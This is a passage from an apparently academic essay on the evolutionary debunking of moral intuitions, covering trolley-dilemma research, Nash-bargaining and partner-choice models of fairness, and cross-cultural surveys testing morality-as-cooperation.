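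More people accepted each sacrifice in countries where it is easy to leave old relationships and form new ones, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67. Awad and colleagues suggest that approving of a sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, which matters more to someone who cannot easily find new friends. Small-scale societies also differ from one another. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance among a farming population in Nicaragua, while *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which people from a remote valley in Papua were less utilitarian than Canadians.

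In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago and colleagues (2022) investigated which feature of the footbridge case people object to. They tested personal force, which is present when your own muscles produce the force that hits the victim. Personal force affected judgements in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In the Western group, its effect also depended on whether the harm was intentional, but the evidence on this was inconclusive in the other two groups.

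Awad and colleagues infer that basic cognitive processes, rather than cultural norms, explain why people everywhere rank the three dilemmas in the same order. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they have no evidence for this. Even if Awad and colleagues are right, the survey results do not show whether people everywhere share an evolved quirk or are all noticing a real moral difference.

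### From the experiments to a moral conclusion

In 2001 Greene's group called their conclusion descriptive and said they had not shown any judgement to be right or wrong. Singer (2005) made the moral argument later, in *Ethics and Intuitions*. He doubts that our common moral intuitions have any force if they are the "biological residue" of our evolutionary history. For most of that history, people could hurt each other only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved an immediate aversion to doing it. They have no such aversion to railway switches, which nobody could use to kill until about two centuries ago. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. In a passage quoted by Hauskeller (2015), he reasons that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, so we should push the stranger as well as throw the switch.

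Berker first rejects some tempting shortcuts. An intuition is not unreliable just because it is emotional, since emotions may help people notice what matters. It is also too quick to dismiss the emotion as a crude rule of thumb. Psychologists can show that people use faulty rules of thumb about probability because they know the right answers, but the right answers about trolleys are what the two sides disagree about. Nor is it enough that deontological intuitions evolved, because utilitarian ones presumably did too. Berker thinks the best version of the argument goes like this:

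1. The emotional process behind deontological intuitions responds to whatever makes a dilemma personal.
2. Whatever makes a dilemma personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So this process responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike utilitarian ones, carry no weight.

Only the first premise is scientific, and it is doubtful. In an example by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of the trolley. You can save them by pushing the tray round, but the tray will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks pushing it is permissible, although it is a personal harm by Greene's definition. Greene has admitted that the definition doesn't work. Deontologists also object to lies and broken promises, which need not injure anyone.

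The second premise is a moral claim, as both Greene and Singer acknowledge. It is plausible if "personal" means "with one's bare hands", but much less plausible if it means "by creating a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one". The second definition is closer to the one Greene used to sort the dilemmas, and some deontologists think the distinction it draws is what matters.

The last step requires another moral premise, that utilitarian intuitions don't have a similar fault. A deontologist will say that they do, because anyone who relies on them treats people as containers of well-being and ignores that the man who dies gets nothing in return. Berker concludes that the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument, which would be just as good without the word "emotional" in its first premise.

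Berker is right about the brain scans, but experiments on behaviour can do more. Suppose a woman thinks it is wrong to push the stranger but acceptable to drop him through a trapdoor by remote control. She also thinks it can't matter whether she uses her muscles. A study like Bago's could give her evidence that she judges the two cases differently because only one involves using her muscles, which she might never have discovered by reflection. She would then have a reason, by her own standards, to change her mind about one of the cases.

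Someone who thinks pushing is wrong but the trapdoor is acceptable can't learn from the experiment which judgment to change. She could decide that pushing is acceptable after all, or that the trapdoor is wrong too. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, eventually concluded that a bystander may not even turn the trolley.

### Whether impartial benevolence escapes

Singer needs at least one moral belief that evolution does not discredit. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) propose universal benevolence, the principle that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. They take it from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who despaired because it seemed just as reasonable for people to pursue only their own good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think evolution resolves this conflict, because selection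 explains why people favour themselves and their families but would not have favoured equal concern for strangers. They attribute the belief in impartiality to reason, which evolved because it was generally useful but also lets people grasp truths that don't help them survive.

In *Evolutionary Debunking of Normative Realism*, Pellegrino (2017) agrees that impartiality is hard to explain by evolution. But the side-taking theory of moral judgement suggests one explanation. Bystanders to a dispute have different relatives and friends, so they could agree on a side more easily if they followed rules that ignored such ties. This might explain why people think rules should apply to everyone alike, but it does not explain why anyone would think a stranger's happiness matters as much as a daughter's.

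A simpler explanation of the belief in impartiality is that people evolved to care about those close to them and then noticed that those people were not special. Kahane argues that this would not justify the belief. Suppose a man feels that he must count every blade of grass in his garden, and someone tells him that he ought to count all the grass in the world because his garden is no different from any other. His new belief is more consistent, but he still has no reason to count grass if he had none to begin with.

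De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that people grasp universal benevolence directly rather than by extending family feeling. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants this but objects that universal benevolence only tells people to weigh everyone's good equally, without specifying what that good is. To get practical guidance from it, de Lazari-Radek and Singer have to add a belief such as that suffering is bad. Hardly any moral belief has a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that avoid injury are more likely to survive and reproduce. If such an explanation discredits a mother's belief that she owes more to her own child, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend their belief about suffering as self-evident, the mother can defend hers in the same way.

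De Lazari-Radek and Singer respond that if evolution casts doubt on every theory of well-being, none of them is at a disadvantage, and we can choose between them on other grounds. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great, and then find out that they all admire him because they were brainwashed. They should doubt whether he is great at all instead of going back to their argument.

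A better reply would be that someone in pain is directly aware that the pain is bad, whereas a mother is not directly aware of a duty in the same way. This may be true, but it is a claim about what pain is like, and defending it would require arguments that don't rely on evolution.

Crisp (2025) questions whether evolution counts against egoism, the view that people have reason to pursue only their own good. Natural selection favours some mixture of concern for oneself and one's relatives, so pure egoism is no closer to what it favours than pure benevolence. Crisp has nevertheless come to find egoism less plausible, mostly for other reasons. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants give up well-being for no reason, and another whose inhabitants are completely unselfish. The first group seems to him less rational. He also doubts that there is a lasting self whose interests an egoist could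 promote.

### Whether local debunking stays local

Kahane's more general objection is that Greene and Singer share the global debunkers' epistemic premise. To keep the argument from applying to all moral beliefs, they have to show that evolution explains only some of them. Kahane accepts that this is possible in principle. Moral beliefs vary a lot between cultures, and if we knew how strongly evolution had influenced each one, we could lower our confidence in them accordingly. But he expects the affected beliefs to include some of our most basic ones.

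This is slightly less worrying because the evidence that evolution explains our moral beliefs is fairly good for only a few, such as those about incest, and weak for most others. That doesn't help Greene and Singer much, though. Their evolutionary explanation of why pushing someone seems worse than flipping a switch is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly, whereas it is hard to doubt that selection made animals avoid pain. Someone who gave up moral beliefs in order of how well evolution explains them would give up the belief that suffering is bad long before the belief that it is wrong to push a stranger off a bridge.

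### Retribution and favouring our own species

The philosopher Isaac Wiegman makes a similar argument against retribution, the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if punishing them does nobody any good. Anger makes people value revenge for its own sake. Wiegman argues that if anger evolved to do this because retaliation had useful results, the retributive intuition is poor evidence that punishment has any value apart from its results.

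Wiegman's reasoning about punishment fits honour cultures well, since men there often take revenge out of shame rather than because they have weighed the benefits. But parents also care about their children's happiness for its own sake, and that concern also evolved because of its results. Anyone who accepts Wiegman's reasoning has to explain why it doesn't also cast doubt on the belief that a child's happiness matters in itself.

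François Jaquet challenges the intuition that human interests matter more than the similar interests of other animals. He argues that it comes largely from tribalism, a tendency to favour one's own group. This argument has an advantage over Greene and Singer's, because almost everyone agrees that tribalism leads people into moral mistakes elsewhere, most obviously racism. People who favour humans can reply that they do so because of human abilities, not because humans are their own group. Psychologists could test this by asking how people would treat an animal with those abilities, or a human without them. Even if tribalism were the cause, someone could say that favouring one's own group is sometimes right, as it seems to be with friends.

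### Whether the method favours a simple theory

Greene and Singer's approach would make it much easier to find a simple principle behind morality. Philosophers have not found a short rule that fits all the common intuitions about trolleys, but utilitarianism fits the rest very well once we discard the intuitions that conflict with it. However, an egoist could discard sympathy in the same way, so debunkers need a reason for discarding intuitions that does not already assume the theory they favour. Singer says there are no morally relevant differences between the switch and footbridge cases, which is close to assuming that only the number of deaths matters.

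Kahane doubts that utilitarianism would survive if people gave up every belief that evolution has influenced. They might have to stop valuing pleasure and health, and care instead about some lofty ideal of human excellence, which he thinks would be closer to Nietzsche's views than to Singer's.

Crisp defends a more modest principle, that there is a reason to produce the greatest happiness when other things are equal. Suppose two acts involve the same injustice and differ only in that one leaves people happier. It is hard to deny that there is a reason to choose that one. But deontologists can accept this principle without concluding that anyone should push the stranger, because they deny that other things are equal when one option is to throw a man under a trolley.

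## Game-theory models in which one rule yields many moralities

Greene and Singer simplify morality by discarding the intuitions that do not fit. Some evolutionary theorists hope to keep most of those intuitions and explain why they vary. They suggest that people in different societies apply one rule under different conditions. They look for this rule using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

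### From helping relatives to choosing partners

Kin selection and reciprocity can explain why people help their relatives and anyone who is likely to help back. In the best-known reciprocal strategy, tit-for-tat, a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, so a player who cheats soon gets cheated in return.

Reciprocity can explain why two people hunt together, but not how they divide the meat. If neither can find another partner, the weaker one is better off accepting a tenth of the catch than going hungry, and that arrangement can last indefinitely. A result in game theory called the folk theorem shows that repeated games usually have a huge number of stable outcomes, many of them very unfair.

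Partner choice narrows the range of outcomes. Cleaner fish on coral reefs eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but sometimes cheat by eating the client's mucus. The client then swims off to another cleaner. It doesn't need to punish the cheat, because losing clients is penalty enough. Cleaners also cheat less when another potential client is watching.

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, argue that human fairness evolved in a similar market. People who offered their partners too little lost them to more generous rivals, and people who offered too much were exploited, so the best strategy was to share costs and benefits impartially.

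In this account, an impartial share is proportional to what each person puts in. Suppose a woman puts three hours into a joint project, her partner puts in one, and together they produce 100. She should get 75 and her partner 25. If she got less than three times her partner's share, she would do better to leave and take the one-hour role in three similar projects. Talented people should also get more, because they would make any other project more productive too.

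This account requires that people be free to leave, and hunter-gatherers seem to have had that freedom. Among the Chenchu of India, a man who quarrelled with his group could usually join one of two or three others, but if he was notorious enough, none of them would keep him for long. Some hunters also divide meat roughly as the theory predicts. When the Efe of central Africa hunt in groups, the man who shoots the first arrow gets 36% of the animal on average, the owner of the dog that chased it gets 21%, and the man who shoots the second arrow gets 9%. These figures show that contributions affect the shares, but nobody has independently measured how much the second arrow contributes.

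The same rule can produce political disagreement when people have different factual beliefs. Europeans support redistribution more than Americans do, and 54% of Europeans think luck determines income, compared with 30% of Americans. Baumard and colleagues suggest that both groups want rewards to match contributions but disagree about whether the poor have had a fair chance. If so, their disagreement is not fundamental. But people may also believe in luck because they already favour redistribution, and the percentages can't show which came first.

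Baumard and colleagues argue that competition for partners can favor people who value fairness for its own sake, not just those who are fair when someone is watching. A person choosing between two equally reliable partners should prefer the one who values fairness in this way, because she is less likely to cheat when she gets the chance. Since people gossip and are good at reading each other's motives, being fair may be the most efficient way to look fair.

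### The Nash product

André, Debove and colleagues (2022), in *Moral cognition as a Nash product maximizer*, turn this account into a formula. They assume that selection favours people who look like good investments to potential partners. In each interaction, taking a bit more brings an immediate profit but makes a person look like a worse investment. In a simple model with two players, evolution settles this trade-off at the point where people maximise the generalised Nash product:

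(*x*₁ − *d*₁)^*w* × (*x*₂ − *d*₂)^(1 − *w*).

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are what the two people get from the agreement, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they would get without one (their fallbacks). The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, allows one person's gain to count for more than the other's. With equal weights, this is the ordinary Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. He showed that it is the only solution that meets a few plausible conditions, such as wasting nothing and treating people in identical positions identically.

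Suppose two people have to divide 100, their weights are equal, and the second has no fallback. If the first gets *x*, the solution depends on the first person's fallback like this:

| First person's fallback | Product to maximise | Division | Each person's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *x*(100 − *x*) | 50 and 50 | 50 |
| 20 | (*x* − 20)(100 − *x*) | 60 and 40 | 40 |
| 40 | (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*) | 70 and 30 | 30 |

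In the first row, an equal split gives a product of 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a 60–40 split gives 2,400. In the second row, a 60–40 split gives 40 × 40 = 1,600, while an equal split gives 30 × 50 = 1,500. In each case, the first person takes the fallback and the two split what is left equally.

Each row could describe a different farming society. In the first, nobody can grow anything alone. In the second, one partner owns a plot that would yield 20 without help, and in the third, the plot would yield 40. People in each society would call their own division fair and might be shocked by the other two, although all three societies follow the same rule.

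The division also depends on how much weight each person's gain receives. The woman who works three hours could earn 60 elsewhere, and her partner could earn 20. If they produce 100 together, equal weights would give each of them half of the extra 20, for totals of 70 and 30. The 75 and 25 split that Baumard and colleagues recommend requires giving her gain a weight of three-quarters.

André and colleagues infer from their model that morality is a single calculator that works out this solution in every area of social life. That makes their theory much simpler than morality-as-cooperation, which lists seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. The inference is bold, since the model covers only two players. As Le Pargneux (2025) explains in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, they extend the model to contracts among whole communities and use it to explain ownership, family duties, punishment and obedience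 to authority.

The theory does not require people to always follow the formula. People cheat when they expect to get away with it, but André and colleagues say that cheating doesn't change people's view of what would have been right. People work out their duty by asking what an observer would think, whether or not there is one. They also don't need to do the algebra. According to resource-rational contractualism, a related theory, they rely on approximations that take little effort, such as rules of thumb.

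### What counts as a fallback

The formula is short, but it needs fallbacks and weights as inputs, and almost any division of the 100 would be fair for some choice of them. The theory is informative only if researchers measure these inputs before they look at what people call fair.

Fallbacks also need a careful definition. Suppose the first person can burn down the second's house, which would leave the second with −40. The product is then *x*(140 − *x*), and the solution gives the first person 70. Hardly anyone would call that fair. In *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, Debove, Baumard and André describe insensitivity to power as a hallmark of human fairness. The partner-choice account can avoid this result by counting only what people could earn with other partners, not the harm they could do to this one. This seems right, but it makes the theory depend on the history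 of partner choice as well as on Nash's formula.

Need is harder for the formula to explain. Suppose the second person is poor, so the first few coins matter much more to him than later ones. If we measure his benefit by the square root of the number of coins he receives, the formula gives him only a third of the 100 coins, because he has more to lose if the talks fail. Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, objects that people often do the opposite and set merit aside to help the needy.

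Baumard and colleagues can explain helping the needy as a form of insurance. Anyone might fall ill or have a bad month's hunting, so everyone benefits if people help whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. This explains why people hold a door for someone two metres away but not fifty. It also fits the Hiwi of South America, who give the largest shares of game to families with dependent children. It is less clear why people should help someone born with a disability they know they will never have, unless they imagine agreeing to help before anyone knew how they would be born.

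Kenneth Binmore, a game theorist whose work Le Pargneux also describes, thinks that when people judge what is fair, they implicitly work out what they would agree to if they knew their identities would be reassigned at random afterwards. In his theory, this procedure is the same everywhere, but each culture has its own standard for comparing one person's gains with another's. Two societies could therefore bargain in the same way and reach different results because they disagree about how much a chief's gain counts against a servant's.

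In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people about two scenarios with supposedly rational outcomes. In one of them, over 80% thought the outcome was immoral. The paper refers to both Nash's bargaining solution and Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Equilibria can be terrible for everyone, so the result would count against Nash's bargaining formula only if the outcome people thought immoral was a bargaining solution.

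### Strict rules and excuses

Societies also differ in how strictly they apply their rules. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, explain this by the difficulty of checking excuses. In their example, two flatmates could each clean when they think it is their turn, which spares anyone who is ill or overworked, but either could invent an excuse. A fixed schedule prevents this, but sometimes makes a flatmate clean while ill.

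In the model, people first decide whether to contribute to a common project, and others then decide whether to trust them. In Lie-Panis and colleagues' illustrative numbers, a contributor normally loses 0.5 and the rest of the group gains 0.75. Someone in hardship would lose 2 by contributing, so excusing that person would be better for everyone on balance. Being trusted afterwards is worth 2.

Suppose 40% of false excuses succeed. Under a flexible norm, a shirker has a 60% chance of losing trust worth 2, an expected loss of 1.2. Under a rigid norm, the loss is always 2. Shirking saves 0.5 now but the loss comes later, so whether people contribute depends on how patient they are. Someone will contribute under the flexible norm only if a future benefit is worth at least 42% as much to them as the same benefit now, compared with 25% under the rigid norm. People between these two figures are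 opportunists who contribute only if nobody accepts excuses.

Only the flexible norm is stable if most people are patient and false excuses are easy to spot, while only the rigid norm is stable if people are less patient and excuses are harder to check. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore expect stricter rules among strangers than among friends. They also point out that people make more allowances for women late in pregnancy than in the early months, when women may need help just as much but the pregnancy is less visible.

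A single concern, finding trustworthy partners, could make some people sound like deontologists and others like consequentialists. But under some conditions both norms are stable. Two societies with the same circumstances and factual beliefs could then have different moralities because of their histories, and a generating principle that took only circumstances and beliefs as inputs could not predict which society had which morality.

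### Why people condemn harmless pleasures

A theory based on mutual benefit has trouble explaining puritanical norms. Many societies condemn lust, gluttony, alcohol, music and dancing, although these often harm nobody else. Other theorists usually attribute these norms to a separate concern for purity, based on disgust. Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2022), in *Moral disciplining*, argue that no separate concern is necessary.

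Fitouchi and colleagues explain puritanism by arguing that cooperation takes self-control. A man has to resist the temptation to cheat his partners, take their food or sleep with their wives. If people believe that drinking and dancing weaken self-control, they will expect a man who does both to become a worse partner, and will condemn him before he has wronged anyone. People praise fasting and meditation because they think these strengthen self-control. They may be wrong about both effects. Fitouchi and colleagues also use the theory to explain why puritanism has declined in rich Western societies.

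On this account, a puritan and a libertine could agree about what people owe each other and disagree only about the effects of pleasures such as dancing. Fitouchi and Nettle tested the idea in a 2025 paper and concluded that people moralise harmless bodily pleasures because they believe these pleasures reduce self-control and cooperativeness.

A purity theorist can reply that the beliefs may come afterwards. Someone who already finds drunkenness disgusting has a motive to believe that it ruins people's characters. A good test would be to convince puritans that a particular pleasure has no effect on self-control and see whether they stop condemning it. If they condemned it just as much, that would count heavily against the cooperation theory. Without such tests, the theory would be too easy to defend, because one can nearly always find some belief that links a forbidden act to cooperation.

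### Moral judgement as a way to choose sides

DeScioli and Kurzban (2013), in *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality*, start from a different problem, which is how bystanders decide whom to support when two people quarrel. If ten neighbours split five against five, they may have a long and damaging fight, but if all ten support the same person, the quarrel ends quickly. So each neighbour wants to join whichever side the others choose.

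When two people quarrel, bystanders could all support the more powerful one, but that person would then be free to exploit everyone else. If bystanders each supported their own friends, they would often end up on opposite sides. DeScioli and Kurzban propose that moral judgement evolved as a third strategy, in which bystanders side against whoever has done something wrong. Bystanders can then choose the same side because everyone can see what the two people did, and nobody can count on winning every quarrel.

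For this to work, the bystanders have to agree on what is wrong, but it hardly matters what they agree on. Suppose a bystander loses nothing by joining the majority and 10 by joining the minority. If the others side against whoever struck first, he should too, and the same holds if they side against whoever ate pork. Both rules are stable, even if they benefit their followers in no other way. The theory therefore explains why people have moral rules and allows for enormous variety in them, but it provides no principle for predicting which society will forbid what.

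DeScioli (2015), in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, argues that the evidence favours this theory over cooperation-based theories, because people judge actions more than their intended consequences. The trolley dilemmas show why this is a problem for contractualists. If the six people in danger made an agreement before knowing their positions, each would have a five in six chance of being one of the five, so they should allow both the switch and the push. If they made it afterwards, the one who would die should refuse both. Neither agreement explains why most people accept the switch and reject the push. A contractualist could reply that people would fear living under a rule that lets strangers push them off bridges, but this requires an extra assumption.

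DeScioli's theory doesn't explain the difference either. It predicts rules about actions, but "never push anyone" and "never touch railway points" would coordinate bystanders equally well.

The theory also has trouble explaining what moral rules have in common. If their content were arbitrary, it would be surprising that nearly every society restricts violence within the group. DeScioli and Kurzban could reply that people argue about which rules to adopt, and that almost everyone gains from a rule against unprovoked attacks, but then mutual benefit would explain much of the content. The two theories may be partly compatible, with side-taking explaining why uninvolved people condemn wrongdoers and bargaining explaining many of the things they condemn.

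### What models can and cannot show

A model can show that a process is sufficient to produce a norm. This is useful because people's guesses about what would evolve are often wrong, and a model forces theorists to state their assumptions. But a model does not show that the process happened, since other processes may produce the same norm.

Equal division evolves in many different models. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* lists models in which it evolves through empathy, spite, random drift, mistakes in learning, or people interacting mainly with their neighbours. In another family of models, two players each demand a share of a resource and get nothing if their demands add up to more than there is. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) reports that populations in which everyone demands half evolve more readily than populations with unequal demands. Partner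 choice also produces equal shares, but this is weak evidence for partner choice because so many other models do the same. A better test is whether a model gives larger shares to people who contribute more, which the partner-choice model does.

Small technical assumptions can also change the result. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) studies societies in which a division emerges gradually from the choices of many people who sometimes make mistakes. It uses the logit rule, under which people make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it. In one version, where people depart from the existing norm only in their own favour, the population settles on a new bargaining solution that differs from Nash's. We can't tell which formula to expect without knowing how our ancestors made mistakes, and there is no obvious way to find that out.

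A model could describe history correctly without showing that its result is morally right. Suppose a landlord has a fallback of 40 because his grandfather seized the tenants' fields. The Nash bargaining solution gives him 70 and the tenant 30, and after a few generations both families may call this fair. Binmore accepts that norms of fairness reflect "the historical accidents frozen into the power structure" of a society. The tenant could accept the formula and still object that the landlord had no right to a fallback of 40.

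## What records and surveys of many societies show

A model of how moral norms might evolve has to match the norms people actually hold. The theory of morality-as-cooperation predicts that people everywhere share the same seven values, and its supporters have compared it with written records of hundreds of societies.

### Seven values in 60 societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) start from kin selection and reciprocity and add other problems that cooperation can solve. People who want to hunt together have to coordinate. People who want the same thing can avoid a damaging fight if the weaker gives way, if they split it, or if whoever had it first keeps it. Curry and colleagues predict that people in every society will consider the behaviours that solve these problems morally good.

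They tested this on a standard sample of 60 societies from around the world, using the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies. The archive has at least 1,200 pages on each society in the sample, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived in each society for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources and noted whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad.

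| Behaviour | Problem it helps to solve | Favourable observations | Societies where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | Sharing resources among relatives | 214 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | Coordinating for mutual benefit | 127 | 73% |
| Reciprocating | Stopping cheats from exploiting others | 151 | 72% |
| Being brave | Settling conflicts by showing strength | 101 | 53% |
| Respecting superiors | Settling conflicts by giving way | 133 | 58% |
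| Dividing disputed resources | Settling conflicts over things people can split | 17 | 15% |
| Respecting property | Settling conflicts by recognising who had something first | 218 | 90% |

Of 962 observations, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who according to one ethnographer admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs presented respect for property as good among the Chuuk, so even they do not reject it as a society.

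This is good evidence against John Locke's claim that for almost any moral rule, there are whole societies that reject it. Its strength for each rule depends on how many societies had relevant passages. If one society in twenty thought it bad to respect property, a random sample of 54 societies would have only about a 6% chance of including none of them. But Curry and colleagues found passages about dividing disputed resources in just nine societies. Even if one society in four disapproved of dividing them, a random sample of nine would have about an 8% chance of including none that did.

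The researchers found an average of 4.4 of the seven values per society. They attribute many of the gaps to the sources, because they found more of the values in societies that the sources covered in more paragraphs (a correlation of 0.43). That is plausible, but if an ethnographer never mentioned bravery, we still don't know what people in that society thought of it.

Deciding what a paragraph was about also took some judgement. Two of the authors coded all the paragraphs, and a third person who didn't know the hypothesis then coded the 1,426 that they considered relevant. Their initial agreement was 0.58 overall, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.14 for dividing disputed resources, mainly because the third coder had included sharing in general. They then discussed their differences until they agreed on everything. The low initial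 agreement does little to weaken the main result, because the coders disagreed only about whether a passage counted, never about whether it was favourable or unfavourable.

A more serious problem is that the coding rules made unfavourable observations unlikely. A paragraph counted as approval if it merely contained the words "property rights" or "family loyalty". The categories were also broad enough to hide disagreements. Seeking revenge for an injury counted as reciprocity, and so did forgiving someone who apologises, so a society that demands revenge and one that demands forgiveness would both count as valuing reciprocity. This would hide the disagreement between the Montenegrin and the Londoner. Other records that Curry and colleagues cite show that societies differ over revenge. One survey found that 48 of 80 societies prescribe it. In another, 90 of 168 societies considered it legitimate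 for a family to avenge its members, and 38 considered it a duty.

The study also looked only for cooperative behaviours, so it can show that people moralise cooperation, but not that they moralise only cooperation. Curry and colleagues say they came across rules about hard work, truth-telling, chastity, gossip, and what gods and ancestors expect, and that it remains to be seen whether the theory can explain these.

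### Why shared values leave room for dispute

People who share all seven values can still disagree about which matters most. Besides the Chuuk case, Curry and colleagues found 18 passages in which two of the values conflicted. In nine, the conflict was between helping one's family and helping one's group. In two it was between family and bravery, and in another two between family and authority. The other five each involved a different pair, such as deferring to a superior and respecting property.

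In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an ancient example. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both presumably valued family and respect for property, so a survey of the kind Curry and colleagues carried out would show no difference between them.

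Seven values can be ranked by importance in 5,040 ways (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), even if the ranking never changes with the situation. A generating principle would have to predict from a society's circumstances which ranking its members adopt. Morality-as-cooperation predicts that people give priority to whichever type of cooperation benefits them most where they live. Curry and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they recorded only whether each value was present. They had the impression that some societies put revenge above everything else and others put group unity above revenge. Correctly predicting which societies do which would be much better evidence for the theory than the 961 favourable observations.

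### Objections to morality-as-cooperation

The psychologist Paul Bloom asks in his comment what would count against the theory. Some utilitarians deny that people have special duties to their relatives, and anarchists reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues reply that such people are outliers who may have few family commitments or may be trying to invent new morals that will not last. The first suggestion can at least be tested, but the second would let defenders of the theory dismiss almost any moral view that had not become popular.

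Bloom also thinks morality is about more than cooperation. People care a lot about what happens to a dead body, and their outrage at a man who has sex with a pig is hardly about whether he cooperates well. Curry and colleagues answer that corpses can spread disease, and that many sexual rules are about cooperation. Infidelity breaks a contract, and promiscuity threatens the partnerships in which people raise children. Those two explanations are reasonable. But Curry and colleagues also say bestiality is shameful because it suggests a man cannot attract a mate, and by that reasoning people should also condemn men for being shy.

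Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who prefer the side-taking theory, say the Indian taboo on killing cows has led to overgrazing and hunger without regulating cooperation. Curry and colleagues suggest that people may see cows as family, as a badge of their group, as deserving gratitude or as a sign of wealth. Any of these could be true, but a theory with seven kinds of cooperation to draw on will nearly always have one that fits, especially since it also allows any value to be overridden by another. It would be more impressive to predict which animals a society protects without already knowing the answer.

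Smith and Kurzban also describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Both knew who had done what. Curry and colleagues reply that their theory predicts this, because people faced with several ways of cooperating will prefer the one that suits them. If they are right, a principle that predicts people's moral judgements must take into account who they are and what they stand to gain, as well as what happened.

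### Counting moral words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) made a dictionary for each of the seven values and used a computer to count how many of its words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about the ethics of 256 societies. The family dictionary, for example, includes "clan", "cousinly" and "supermom". They conclude that most of the values are present in most societies, with only small differences between regions and between ways of making a living.

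Word counts are weak evidence for this. Alfano and colleagues point out that the method can't tell "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad". It also finds values that are not there. They checked it on 2,436 paragraphs from the original 60 societies, 138 of which human coders had marked as about family values. The method flagged 579, and only 110 of those were correct. It was right about 80% of the paragraphs overall, but labeling every paragraph as not about family values would have been right about 94% of the time. The method also found fairness as a value in 58% of the original societies, while human coders found it in 15%.

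Alfano and colleagues argue that the method probably makes similar errors in both groups of societies, so the values are probably about as common in the new group as in the old one. That is a reasonable guess, but the second study is not an independent test because it shares a theory, an archive and an author with the first.

The passages they then read themselves are more informative because some look like counterexamples. The !Kung of southern Africa don't value fighting, and their heroes are healers. The Bedouin take pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Among the Sarakatsani, Greek shepherds who avenge insults to their families, even the victims of an animal thief admire him if he doesn't get caught. One ethnographer reports that the Navajo insist on repaying every favour, but another reports that they have no concept of a moral obligation to do so.

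Alfano and colleagues interpret these cases as conflicts between values, such as courage outweighing property. This interpretation fits the thieves, since the ethnographer of the Sarakatsani adds that their bravery does not make the theft less illegal. It fits the !Kung less well, because they seem not to care about bravery in battle. The Navajo case may show only that ethnographers make mistakes. In Montenegro, the neighbours of two feuding clans badly wanted the feud to end but deeply respected a clan that kept seeking revenge. So people there also felt the conflict between revenge and peace, and disagreed with outsiders mainly about how to resolve it.

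### What people say when nobody gives them a list

The coders in these studies looked for seven values that a theory had picked in advance. In *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues instead asked more than 600 people at eight field sites to list up to five behaviours that make someone a good person and up to five that make someone a bad one. They scored each answer between 0 and 1, with earlier answers scoring higher, so if someone listed four behaviours and put sharing second, sharing scored 0.75. Then they averaged each behaviour's scores over everyone, counting 0 for people who didn't mention it.

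Overall, the leading answers for a good person were sharing, helpfulness and honesty. For a bad person they were theft, dishonesty, violence, and using drugs or alcohol. Theft scored highest of all, at 0.26. The top answers at each site varied more, leaving out vague ones such as "has a good heart":

| Site | A good person | A bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal Tanna, Vanuatu | Shares | Steals |
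| Inland Tanna, Vanuatu | Is hospitable | Steals |
| Hadza foragers, Tanzania | Is loving | Murders |
| Indo-Fijians, Lovu | Is honest | Steals |
| Yasawa, Fiji | Goes to church | Steals |
| Mauritius | Speaks well | Is violent |
| Marajó, Brazil | Is helpful | Is ignorant or arrogant |
| Tyva Republic, Russia | Is honest | Is dishonest |

These lists support morality-as-cooperation on sharing, helping and theft. But honesty and violence are among the most common answers, and neither has a category of its own in the theory. Curry and colleagues deny that harm is a basic moral category, because people approve of harm in self-defence and punishment. That explains the exceptions people make, but not why violence comes to mind so readily. The answers about drink and drugs may fit Fitouchi and colleagues' explanation of puritanical norms. Purzycki and colleagues say people may see intoxication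 as a cause of bad behaviour, though they may also think it bad in itself.

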